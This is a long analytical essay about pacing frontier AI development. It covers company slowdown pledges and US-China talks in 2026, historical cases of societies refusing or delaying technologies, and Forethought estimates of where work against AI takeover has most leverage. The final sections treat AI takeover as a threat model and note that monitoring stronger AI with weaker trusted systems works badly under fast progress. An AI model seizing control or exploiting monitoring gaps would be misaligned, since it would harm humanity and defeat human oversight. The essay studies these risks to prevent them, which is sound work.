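On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for American legislation. One of them, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), is that a company must wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to prove its safeguards before passing each limit. Sacks objected that large companies can absorb the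 fixed costs of such rules more easily than small ones.

### What companies did on their own

Supporting a slowdown is much easier than slowing down. In February 2026, before any of these appeals, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. A company can easily withdraw a promise like this, since no rival gave anything in exchange for it.

By the end of the year, Anthropic was again accepting some constraints on its work. It had begun working with embedded evaluators and had postponed the main training of its next leading model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that no accident forced this delay of at least six weeks, and that Amodei promised to extend it if safety had not improved enough by January. Smaller research projects continued, which will recover some of the lost time.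 Anthropic also decided not to use a newly trained model for research on more capable systems during the model's first fourteen days.

These downsides are real but modest. Amodei himself says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, or their rivals will overtake them. The leader in "Racing to the Precipice" faces the same limit. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, so six weeks is about a fifth of the US lead. Anthropic also has to worry about OpenAI, which is much closer.

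ChinaTalk also argues that America's lead is more secure than it looks. Chinese companies learn from American models and methods, and would otherwise be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have less to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. The United States could then regulate without first reaching an agreement with China. This conclusion depends on an estimate of how much Chinese companies gain from learning from American ones, which is hard to check from outside.

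Amodei describes another way for caution to spread without a treaty. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. If caution attracts enough good staff and customers, a company can benefit from holding back even if it faces the choice only once, and the companies are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that staying there also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence. Hiring can reward practices that are easy to copy, but it is less likely to persuade a company to give up first place.

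### What anyone has agreed

In August 2026, when several AI companies seemed to be holding back, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the lull to a yellow flag in motor racing. Drivers slow down under a yellow flag because the rules forbid anyone to overtake. Siegler noted that the AI companies had no such formal agreement.

Competition law may stop AI companies from agreeing to slow down together. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* explains that a joint slowdown could count as a cartel, and that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. OpenAI also doesn't say in its proposal what would happen to a company that broke the limits. It suggests measuring a model's intelligence by how well the model predicts text, but OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate this differently. Without a common measure,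 companies might not recognise when a competitor had broken the limits.

On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which they promised to police themselves. In early December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Ya Libnan reported that there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* describes how the channel might help if one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure, since the victim might otherwise mistake an accident for an attack. Its value will depend on what counts as an incident and who responds to reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same article, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for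 the foreseeable future".

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, but that Washington had tightened chip export restrictions just before the meeting. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control, while Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of it. The next day, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has announced a limit on what the other may build, or a way to inspect it.

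We can't learn much from three months of diplomacy about what nineteen years could achieve, given how long the ozone and nuclear agreements took. The timing may tell us more, since companies asked for limits after AI had begun to speed up its own development and had caused a visible accident. A long wait without such warnings might not bring an agreement any closer. But if people take coordination seriously only when AGI seems near, they will be negotiating when a decisive win is most likely and a truce is hardest to keep.

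### A trap or a disagreement

Some people doubt that AI developers face a coordination problem. Executives and their families would die in a catastrophe like everyone else, and they would share in the new medicines and wealth if AI went well, so their private interests may already be close to society's. On this view, companies move fast mainly because they think the danger is small or the benefits enormous, and most would do the same without competitors.

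Suppose a year's delay would reduce AI's potential value by 1% and the chance of losing everything by a tenth. Someone who puts that chance at 20% would see it fall by 2 percentage points and should want the delay. Someone who puts it at 2% would see it fall by only 0.2 points and should refuse, even with no rivals. A treaty to delay would not resolve this disagreement, because the second person doesn't want the delay.

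The opposing argument is that each company counts only the danger it adds to what its rivals already create. If its rivals would run a 10% risk anyway, a company may accept 11% to improve its chance of winning. The others can then reason the same way, starting from 11%. Being first can also decide whether a company makes huge profits or goes bankrupt, and whether a government gains power over its rivals or becomes subject to theirs.

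The two accounts lead to different predictions. If companies are caught in a trap, they should lobby for rules that slow everyone down, even while they race. Sceptics could once reply that companies weren't doing this, but that reply is much weaker after the events of 2026. Self-interest could still explain part of the lobbying, as Sacks claims, since the leading companies would benefit from rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

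People still disagree, however. Amodei calls a complete pause undesirable as well as infeasible, because he values AI's benefits and believes that careful developers can build it safely. When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, did not think the industry needed one, though Nvidia earns more when companies build more. Trump's remark about winning suggests that he thinks the race is worth winning and does not want a way out of it.

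If the main obstacle to coordination is disagreement about how dangerous AI is, extra years help by producing evidence. If it is a coordination trap, they help only if somebody uses them to build inspection and enforcement. Embedded evaluators could help in either case, because the access that lets them check whether a company is keeping its promises also lets them see how its models behave.

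## What past technologies and institutions show

Anyone who wants to slow AI down has to go without something that helps their rivals, at least for a while. People have refused other technologies and institutions on these terms, some for only a few years and others for centuries. Britain gave up slavery and then pressed its rivals to do the same.

### Farming

The spread of farming is Assadi's main example of a change that competition imposed. Growing wheat feeds more people than hunting and gathering on the same land, so farming communities grew larger and tended to win fights with foragers over territory.

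Skeletons give some idea of how much early farmers' health suffered. Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to those predictions, early farmers were almost four centimetres shorter than the foragers before them, probably because of poor food and disease. The economist Samuel Bowles estimated in 2011 that the first cereal farmers got no more food from an hour's work than foragers did.

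Short skeletons don't prove that people disliked farming, since a family might accept worse health in return for stored grain, a permanent house or more children. But ancient DNA shows that farming reached most of Europe with migrating farmers, so many foragers probably never got to choose, because they lost their land to larger groups.

Farming spread very slowly, taking about 2,500 years to get from Greece to Britain. If farmers' numbers grew 0.1% a year faster than foragers' (an invented figure), farmers would need about 4,600 years to go from 1% of the population to half. In southern Scandinavia, foragers lived near farmers and traded with them for more than a thousand years before farming spread there around 4000 BC. Plentiful fish may have let the foragers support enough people to hold their land. Individual communities could thus refuse farming for dozens of generations, but no one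 could stop it from spreading across the continent.

### Firearms in Japan

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers, and lords who used them well defeated those who didn't. The Tokugawa family then unified the country and defeated its last major rival in 1615. The family put down a large revolt in 1638, and Japan then had two centuries of peace, during which its guns hardly changed.

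Noel Perrin, a professor of English, made Japan's return from guns to swords famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). In his account, the government restricted gunmaking to licensed workshops and then ordered fewer and fewer guns. The samurai, Japan's warrior class, disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman, and they went back to the sword. Perrin thought this gave some hope to people who wanted to control nuclear weapons.

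Later historians reject much of this story. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) shows that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them against boar and deer. Villages could own more guns than the local lord's troops did, but farmers who rioted usually left them at home. The samurai also kept units of gunners. Japan therefore kept its guns but stopped improving them and largely stopped using them on people.

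When the Tokugawa rulers chose to license guns, they had no equal in Japan and no foreign navy threatened them. Some Japanese officials began to study Western gunnery after learning that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42. American warships arrived in 1853. Over the next fifteen years, the government and the regional lords bought hundreds of thousands of Western rifles, and in 1868 an alliance of well-armed regions overthrew the Tokugawa.

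This is good evidence that a ruler without rivals can neglect a weapon for a very long time. But the policy began after one side had won and ended when new rivals appeared, so it is weak evidence that rivals could agree to neglect one.

### Local power stations in Britain

Thomas Hughes, a historian of technology, compared the electricity supplies of Chicago, Berlin and London in *Networks of Power* (1983). Just before the First World War, Greater London had 65 electricity suppliers, 70 power stations and ten frequencies. A lamp or motor that worked in one district might not work in the next. Chicago and Berlin relied on a few large stations, which produced cheaper power.

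London's engineers knew how to build larger electricity systems. But British law let local councils run their own supply or buy out private companies, and many councils valued this independence more than cheap electricity. Supply remained divided this way from the 1880s until the First World War, when arms factories needed much more power. The government then pressed neighbouring suppliers to link their systems and discouraged small new stations.

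When the war ended, some of the old freedom returned. Parliament passed an electricity law in 1919 but removed the powers that would have forced suppliers to merge. It did not create a central board until 1926, and the board's national grid began to operate in the 1930s. The war therefore sped up the change without completing it. Large networks would probably have come anyway, since Chicago and Berlin built theirs in peacetime, and British choices mainly delayed them by a few decades.

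### The abolition of slavery

In 1780 slavery was legal in much of the world, and Britain was the leading slave-trading nation. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argues that abolition might easily not have happened.

He draws on *Moral Capital* (2006), in which the historian Christopher Leslie Brown asks why an organised campaign against slavery began in Britain after decades in which many people disliked slavery but did nothing about it. Brown emphasises a small network of Quakers and evangelical Christians, and the American Revolution, in which Britons and Americans accused each other of hypocrisy over slavery. After Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade was a way to restore its moral reputation. Defeat also took the slaveholders of the American South out of the empire. If Britain had kept those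 colonies, the campaigners would have faced a much stronger pro-slavery lobby.

MacAskill also points to the Netherlands, which was rich and commercial but never developed a mass movement against slavery. It freed the slaves in its Caribbean colonies only in 1863.

The main rival explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that slavery had helped finance British industry, and that British capitalists turned against the sugar colonies when these became costly. Seymour Drescher disputed this view in *Econocide* (1977), using trade figures to show that the slave colonies were still growing and valuable to Britain when Parliament banned the slave trade. David Beck Ryden has since revived part of the economic case, arguing that planters had produced too much sugar by 1807 and that falling prices weakened their opposition to the ban.

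To abolish slavery, the British government paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of its yearly spending, and paid the slaves nothing. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the effort against the slave trade, including lost business and naval patrols, cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867.

These costs are strong evidence against the idea that Britain abolished slavery because abolition was profitable, but they don't show that the economy was irrelevant. As a growing industrial country, Britain could afford the expense and had many voters and petitioners who owned no slaves. Enslaved people also influenced how Britain weighed abolition, through the revolution in Haiti and a large revolt in Jamaica in 1831, two years before Parliament voted to abolish slavery.

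Ending slavery put Britain's colonies at a competitive disadvantage. Their sugar production fell, while Cuba and Brazil, which still used slaves, expanded theirs. In 1846 Parliament began to remove the taxes that had kept out Cuban and Brazilian sugar, and British consumers were soon eating sugar grown by slaves again. But Britain had the world's strongest navy and used it to seize slave ships. It also paid or pressed other governments to sign treaties against the slave trade, and in 1850 it sent warships into Brazilian ports, after which Brazil finally suppressed the trade. Slavery itself ended in the United States after a civil war, and in Brazil in 1888.

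So Britain made a real sacrifice for moral reasons, then used its power to make rivals do the same. Slavery in the Americas ended 81 years after Britain banned the slave trade. We can't tell whether abolition would otherwise have come fifty years later or never. Industrialization alone did not rule out slavery, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to work. Even a delay could have had permanent effects, because a technology that locked in the world's institutions in 1780 would have locked in slavery too.

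### Whether inventions come in a fixed order

A society might be free to ban slavery but have no choice about what it invents. Heilbroner (1967) argues in *Do Machines Make History?* that technology advances along one main path. People cannot build steam mills before they have mastered hand mills, or nuclear power stations before they understand electricity. His evidence is that different people often make the same discovery at about the same time, most advances are small steps from what already exists, and experts can often predict the general direction of progress.

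He gives two reasons for such an order. Inventors can use only the knowledge of their time, and they depend on other industries to make their parts. James Watt understood how his steam engine should work before he could get a piston that fitted its cylinder well. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century but never completed it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, including AI that can replace all human workers. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting readers to join. They would gain if talented engineers believed that refusing to help makes no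 difference. This doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to check their examples carefully.

Inventors have sometimes arrived at the same technology at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to produce cheap aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in 1937, in Britain and Germany. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton concluded that such multiple discoveries are the normal pattern in science, and that the exceptions, discoveries made only once, need explaining.

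Suppose an invention has just become possible and twenty laboratories each have a 10% chance of making it in any year. There is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds in the first year, and a 61% chance that two or more do. If one laboratory refuses to take part, the chance that somebody succeeds falls only to 86%. With just two laboratories, one refusal cuts it from 19% to 10%. Simultaneous invention is therefore a sign that many people are searching, and a single refusal matters much more when few are able to search.

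Hall and Héroult relied on the same body of chemistry. Their discoveries show that people with the same knowledge often take the same next step, but not that a world with a different history would have had that knowledge.

Societies that had no contact with each other offer a better test. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had been separated from Europe's for more than ten thousand years. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish still had in common, including irrigation, cities with street grids, monarchs, tax officials and armies. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

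In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that the two societies also differed in important ways. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on small figures but never used them for transport, even though the Maya built wide, straight roads. The usual explanation is that they had no large animals to pull carts, but Drago points out that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. The Inca Empire is an even better example, because it governed millions of people without wheeled vehicles or ordinary writing. Its officials kept records on knotted strings.

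Drago also accuses Barnett and colleagues of changing their claim. They first say that all technologies appear soon after they become possible, but later say only that nobody can stop those that bring quick and overwhelming advantages. If people can identify these technologies only after they spread, no evidence could disprove the narrower claim. Drago has a commercial interest too, because he co-founded an AI company and argues for AI that assists workers instead of replacing them.

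His best example of steering is renewable energy. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for decades while they were too expensive to compete, and both are now cheap in many places. (He says they produce close to half of all electricity, but all renewable sources together produced about a third in 2024.) This shows that people can change which technology brings the largest advantage, though it doesn't refute the claim that they will build whichever one does.

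Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, collects cases of premodern societies that took unusual technological paths, such as Cahokia, a large hierarchical society in North America that had no writing. In *No True Scotland*, he examines several definitions of a real technological civilisation that a determinist could use to exclude such societies, and rejects them all. For example, if only societies with monuments, roads and armies count, it is circular to conclude that all civilisations develop them. Counting only societies that contributed to the industrial revolution doesn't work either, because historians disagree about what caused it.

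Heilbroner later accepted that technical change before capitalism looks more contingent, because market forces did not yet direct it. Peter Perdue, quoted in the notes to *No True Scotland*, objected that farming societies also innovated and that the industrial revolution was less of a break than people assume. Maas adds that slow change can make an invention's effects easier to study, because the next invention doesn't interrupt them.

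His cases are good evidence that several paths can work for a long time. But many of these societies developed far from stronger rivals. The Inca managed without writing until the Spanish arrived with steel, horses and new diseases, and their empire then fell within a few decades. That fits Dafoe's claim that societies' freedom to differ depends on competition being mild.

In a footnote, Heilbroner quotes S. C. Gilfillan, a sociologist of invention, who counted 21 basically different ways to fly and four ways to make uranium explosive. Heilbroner uses this count to argue that inventions arrive in clusters rather than at random. But the count also suggests that once a goal is within reach, there may be many ways to achieve it, and people may be able to choose a safer one. In Progress Forum's *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, suspects that different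 histories would change the timing, order and details of inventions but still lead to similar basic technologies.

A difference of a few years in when a discovery is made can have large consequences. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and split the atom without realising it. German chemists identified the result only in December 1938, nine months before the Second World War began. If Fermi had understood his experiment, several governments, including Germany's, would have had four more years to work on a bomb. The delay may have affected who got nuclear weapons first.

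### The QWERTY keyboard

Most English-language keyboards still use QWERTY, a letter layout from the 1870s. The economic historian Paul David made it the standard example of path dependence in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak patented a different layout in 1936. David reported that, in US Navy experiments, its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. If so, an early accident had locked typists into a clearly worse keyboard, much as Arthur's model allows.

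Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy study had serious flaws and that Dvorak may have been involved in it. In a better-controlled government test in 1956, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout did not gain enough to justify the cost. Other studies found that the layout was at most slightly faster than QWERTY. QWERTY also competed with other layouts in its early years, so its success was not simply due to a lack of alternatives.

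Suppose a typist loses one month's output while retraining on a new keyboard layout. If the new layout is 5% faster, recovering the loss takes twenty months, and many offices will reasonably refuse to switch. If it is 30% faster, recovering the loss takes a little over three months, and a company that switched would soon have an advantage. Liebowitz and Margolis have the better evidence about speed, so QWERTY shows that accidents can settle a detail for 150 years when the alternatives are almost equally good, but not that they can lock in a much worse technology.

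### The same invention, different uses

Even if inventions arrived in a fixed order, people would still have to decide what to do with them. Heilbroner mentions that Hero of Alexandria built a small steam engine in ancient times, long before anyone used one to drive a mill. He also warns against exaggerating a machine's effect on society. Japan had female office workers but hardly any typewriters, though people often credit the typewriter with bringing women into offices.

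Industrial machinery did not determine who would own it. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar factories, and both needed managers, engineers and strict working hours, but only in the United States were most factories privately owned. Heilbroner predicted that computers would require technicians and bureaucrats, but he did not claim to know whether capitalists or communist officials would employ them. If the same is true of AI, the technology will leave open much about who controls it.

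Such differences can last for decades, as they have with nuclear power. France gets about two thirds of its electricity from it, while Italy voted against it in 1987, closed its last reactors in 1990, and has had none running for more than thirty years. Barnett and colleagues reply that countries can easily give up nuclear power because coal, gas and dams can replace it. Italy's experience supports this, since it burns gas and imports electricity from France. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, because nothing else is as powerful, and several countries have built them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

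They also list attempts at control that failed. Catholic rulers censored printing but could not stop Protestantism, smugglers took British machine designs abroad despite an export ban, and in the 1990s the American government gave up trying to restrict strong encryption. By contrast, Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that states have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of promising technologies, including some that people at the time thought were inevitable.

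Lists like these can show that both outcomes happen, but not how often each one does. To estimate that, a researcher would have to define in advance what counts as an attempt at restraint, find all such attempts and record how long each one lasted.

### Competition between states in numbers

In *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013), Peter Turchin, Thomas Currie, Edward Turner and Sergey Gavrilets tested how war affected the growth of large states. They divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares a hundred kilometres wide and simulated the years from 1500 BC to AD 1500. Communities in the model can have institutions that help large numbers of strangers cooperate. These institutions take resources to maintain, so they tend to disappear in peacetime, but they help communities win wars, and winners impose their institutions on the losers. Chariots, cavalry and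 other military technologies make war more intense as they spread, while mountains make territory easier to defend.

The team then compared the simulation with maps of where large states existed. The model explained 65% of the variation, but only 16% when they removed the spread of military technology.

This supports the view that war selected for large, well-organised states. But in the simulation the new weapons spread from the grasslands of central Eurasia, and trade, crops or ideas that spread from the same region could have produced a similar map. The model also predicts only where and when large states arose, not whether they were Buddhist or Christian or how they treated their poor. Many things people care about could therefore still have depended on choice or luck.

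Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, study a more recent period and ask why many countries sometimes adopt many new technologies at once. In their model, existing companies lobby the government to block new technology. If the government expects a challenge from abroad, blocking becomes riskier, so the government is more likely to side with consumers who want the technology. Joseph Stalin gave this reason in 1931, when he said the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and must catch up in ten years or "go under".

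The data cover twenty technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. To measure how unevenly power is distributed, Milner and Solstad calculate each country's share π of the world's people, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, and energy use. For n countries, concentration is

√[(Σπ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)].

The index of how concentrated power is among countries is 0 if all countries are equally powerful and 1 if one country has all the power. If two of ten countries each had half of the power, it would be 0.67. Its actual value varied between 0.22 and 0.42.

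Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. A fall in the concentration index from 0.28 to 0.24 was associated with a rise in the yearly growth of technology use per person from 4.26% to 5.6%. Over nineteen years, use would slightly more than double at the slower rate and nearly triple at the faster one. The result holds after they control for war, civil war, democracy and how much nearby countries used each technology. Changes in concentration also helped predict later changes in adoption.

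The evidence is weaker than 82,567 observations would normally provide, because concentration is the same for every country in a given year. There are only 188 years to compare, and neighbouring years are very similar. The yearly data still show a strong relationship, but much of it could be due to a few large events, such as the world wars, or to another factor that changed slowly over the same two centuries.

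If the result is right, states will find it harder to refuse AI in a world of many evenly matched powers. Milner and Solstad add that a few dominant states can more easily restrict a technology together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited the spread of nuclear technology. Whether a longer wait made restraint easier or harder would then depend partly on how many strong rivals there were at the end of it.

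### Effects that last for centuries

Some decisions seem to shape people's lives long after the institutions they created have gone. From 1573 to 1812, Spain required more than 200 communities in what are now Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell compared places just inside the boundary of the forced-labour area with places just outside it, which should have had similar land and climate.

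Households inside the boundary now consume about 25% less, and the share of children with stunted growth is about 6 percentage points higher. Dell attributes part of the difference to large landowners. Spain kept them out of the area so that they wouldn't compete with the mines for workers, but elsewhere they used their influence to get roads built. If she is right, a colonial official's choice of boundary still affects people more than four centuries later. He could easily have chosen a different boundary, but nobody steered the lasting effect. He wanted miners and couldn't have foreseen which villages would have better roads in the twenty-first century.

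Economists have published many studies of this kind, and Morgan Kelly doubts many of them. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), he points out that nearby places resemble one another in many ways, so two unrelated characteristics can appear correlated by chance. Suppose a study of 200 towns finds a correlation of 0.3 between an old institution and modern income. If the towns are independent, a correlation this strong is extremely unlikely to arise by chance. But if they form ten regions and the towns within each region are nearly identical, the study has in effect only ten observations, and a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 40% of the time.

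Kelly examined 27 persistence studies from leading journals and replaced each study's historical variable with artificial noise that varied smoothly across the map. For most of the studies, the noise often explained modern outcomes better than the real historical variable did. When he replaced the modern outcome with noise instead, the historical variable could often still "explain" it.

This is a serious problem for studies that compare places spread across a whole country or continent. Comparing places on either side of a boundary, as Dell did, is safer but doesn't remove the problem, since neighbouring districts still share much of their history. Kelly's results show that many published findings would look equally convincing if the past had no lasting effects, but they don't show that it has none. The same caution applies to the map of large states, where neighbouring squares also resemble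 one another.

### What the record leaves out

Historians can study only what survives. *No True Scotland* describes wooden towers that the Kushans built near modern Peshawar in the second century. They dwarfed almost anything in Rome, but lightning burned them down and little trace remained. When a Spanish expedition sailed down the Amazon in the 1540s, a priest on board described large cities and fleets. European diseases then killed most of the inhabitants, and later readers assumed he had made them up. Archaeologists have since found roads, earthworks and signs of widespread cultivation in the region.

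Anyone who looks for lost technologies can find only those that left some evidence, which makes history look more uniform than it was. This makes it hard to test the claim by Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, that old technologies hardly ever disappear completely. The examples in *Technically Lost* of old technologies still in use include hand spinning in Bolivia and oxcarts in Burma.

Gaps in the historical record can also make competition look weaker than it was. A society that gave up a useful weapon and was destroyed by its neighbours within ten years may have left no record of its decision. Japan's decision to give up such a weapon is well known partly because the country survived long enough to reverse it. A list of societies that successfully refused a technology will therefore overstate how often refusal succeeds unless it also includes societies that refused and disappeared.

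There has also been only one world history to study. Before 1492, Europe, Asia and the Americas were separate enough to provide something like two or three independent cases. Farming, cities and states appeared on both sides of the Atlantic, which suggests they were likely once the climate and population allowed them, but wheeled transport and ironworking appeared on only one side. Since 1492 there has effectively been a single case. Many of the countries that abolished slavery, for example, acted under pressure from Britain or copied their neighbours, so they can't all be counted as independent cases.

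Most of these cases lasted much longer than the eighteen years between 2027 and 2045.

| Case | How long people kept the less competitive practice | How long the switch took |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging near farmers in southern Scandinavia | More than 1,000 years | A few centuries |
| Outdated guns in Japan | About 240 years | About 15 years |
| Local power systems in Britain | About 35 years | About 20 years |
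| No nuclear power in Italy | More than 30 years so far | No new reactors yet |

This fits Dafoe's claim that selection takes longer than social choice. An eighteen-year study of any of these places would probably have found people successfully refusing to compete, but one covering Japan from 1600 to 1900 would have found that competition won.

How long a country can keep refusing a technology depends on how much it loses by refusing. Barnett and colleagues use this to explain why nobody has cloned humans. Cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country much advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation, so countries have not yet had a strong reason to abandon their restraint. To illustrate with invented rates, if refusing cloning made a country grow 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than its rivals, its income would be only about 2% below theirs after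 eighteen years. If refusing AI slowed its growth by 5 percentage points a year, its income would be less than half of theirs after the same period. Italy can afford to do without nuclear power, but few governments would accept a loss as large as the one in the AI example unless their rivals accepted it too.

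## Estimates for short, medium and long timelines

No historical case shows how much better or worse AGI would turn out in 2045 than in 2027. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, by two Forethought researchers identified as Mia and Will, gives rough estimates. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The paper aims to find where people who want AI to go well can achieve the most, so it discusses the "leverage" of an effort, meaning how much good the effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be correct.

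Leverage doesn't account for how likely each timeline is. If automation is four times as likely to arrive around 2035 as by the end of 2027, a project designed for 2035 is the better bet, even if a project designed for 2027 would do twice as much good in the timeline it was designed for.

### Preventing a takeover and improving what follows

In an *AI takeover*, AI systems seize control from humanity. Let P be the chance of avoiding a takeover and K the value of the future if humanity avoids one, on a scale from 0 (the value of a future after a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). An effort that raises P to P′ and K to K′ adds

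(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K).

Forethought calls the first term *takeover impact* and the second *trajectory impact*. Suppose, for illustration, that P is 0.8 and K is 0.2. Raising P by one percentage point adds 0.002 to their product, while raising K by one point adds 0.008. Each kind of work is worth more when the other problem is closer to being solved. Preventing an AI takeover achieves little if a dictator then rules forever, and making coups harder achieves nothing if AI takes over anyway.

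Forethought favours focusing work against AI takeover on timelines of two to ten years. If AI arrives early, the risk is probably higher and fewer people will be working on it, so each of them can reduce it more. By 2045, governments and philanthropists may have taken up the problem without any help. Researchers and officials who already know the field should therefore concentrate on the early end of the range. Donors should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. A slower transition might also let donors pay for thousands of equally skilled AI systems to do research, with no recruitment costs.

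For work on the future after a takeover has been avoided, Forethought tentatively favours timelines of ten years or more, mainly because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover. More safety research would be done by then, and progress would probably be slower once AI research was automated. Slower progress would help because many safety plans use weaker, trusted AI systems to watch stronger ones, and those plans work badly if each new system is far ahead of the last. However, today's systems gain a good understanding of human values by learning from human writing, and whatever replaces them by 2045 may not.

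Forethought can't tell whether people could improve K by more in 2027 or in 2045. The movement it belongs to has been growing by 10–25% a year and could be far larger by 2045. But its members now work at or with the leading AI companies, and they would probably have much less access to a government project, especially one in China. A commenter on the forum version of Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* tentatively doubts that this kind of work has more leverage on long timelines. The commenter also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain useful if AGI comes late, and thinks this is less true of work aimed at long timelines if AGI comes early.

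### The four factors

To compare takeover impact across the three dates, Mia and Will needed a value of K for each. They assume that nearly all the expected value lies in *near-best futures*, and that humanity reaches one only if four things go right over roughly the next century:

- No group of fewer than 20 people gains control of almost all the world's resources.
- No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great-power war, ends civilisation or does it lasting damage.
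- Enough of the people with power have good enough values, meaning values that would lead them to a near-best future if they reflected well.
- They do reflect well, and people with different values manage to strike bargains. This fails if, for example, they fix their values too early or suppress important ideas.

Each probability is conditional on no takeover and on the earlier items on the list having gone right, so K is the product of the four.

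| | Mia 2027 | Mia 2035 | Mia 2045 | Will 2027 | Will 2035 | Will 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| K as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
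| K recomputed | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Mia's published value for 2045, 0.14, is a mistake, because her four factors multiply to about 0.16. With the corrected value, a future that begins in 2035 is worth 1.75 times as much as one that begins in 2045, rather than the published 1.93 times. The same ratio for Will rises slightly, from 1.58 to 1.62, because his 2045 factors multiply to 0.042. These corrections don't change the order of the dates for either of them.

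By these ratios, cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world does as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 points in the 2027 world on Mia's figures, or 1.6 points on Will's. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers can achieve the larger cut in the 2027 world, so it advises them to focus on early dates even though K is higher in 2035.

### Why the estimates peak in 2035

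Mia gives enough detail to reproduce her figures for concentrated power. For 2027, she gives China a 10% chance of a decisive strategic advantage and the United States 85%. She estimates about a 50% chance that fewer than 20 people end up in control if China wins, and a 22% chance of a coup if the United States wins. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, and nearly four fifths of it comes from a coup in the United States.

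By 2045 she gives China a 50% chance of dominance and the United States 35%, with an American coup risk of only 7%. The total risk comes to about 27%, slightly above the 25% in her table, and China accounts for nine tenths of it. In 2035 both dangers are below their peaks, because the United States has had time to guard against a coup and China is less likely to lead than in 2045.

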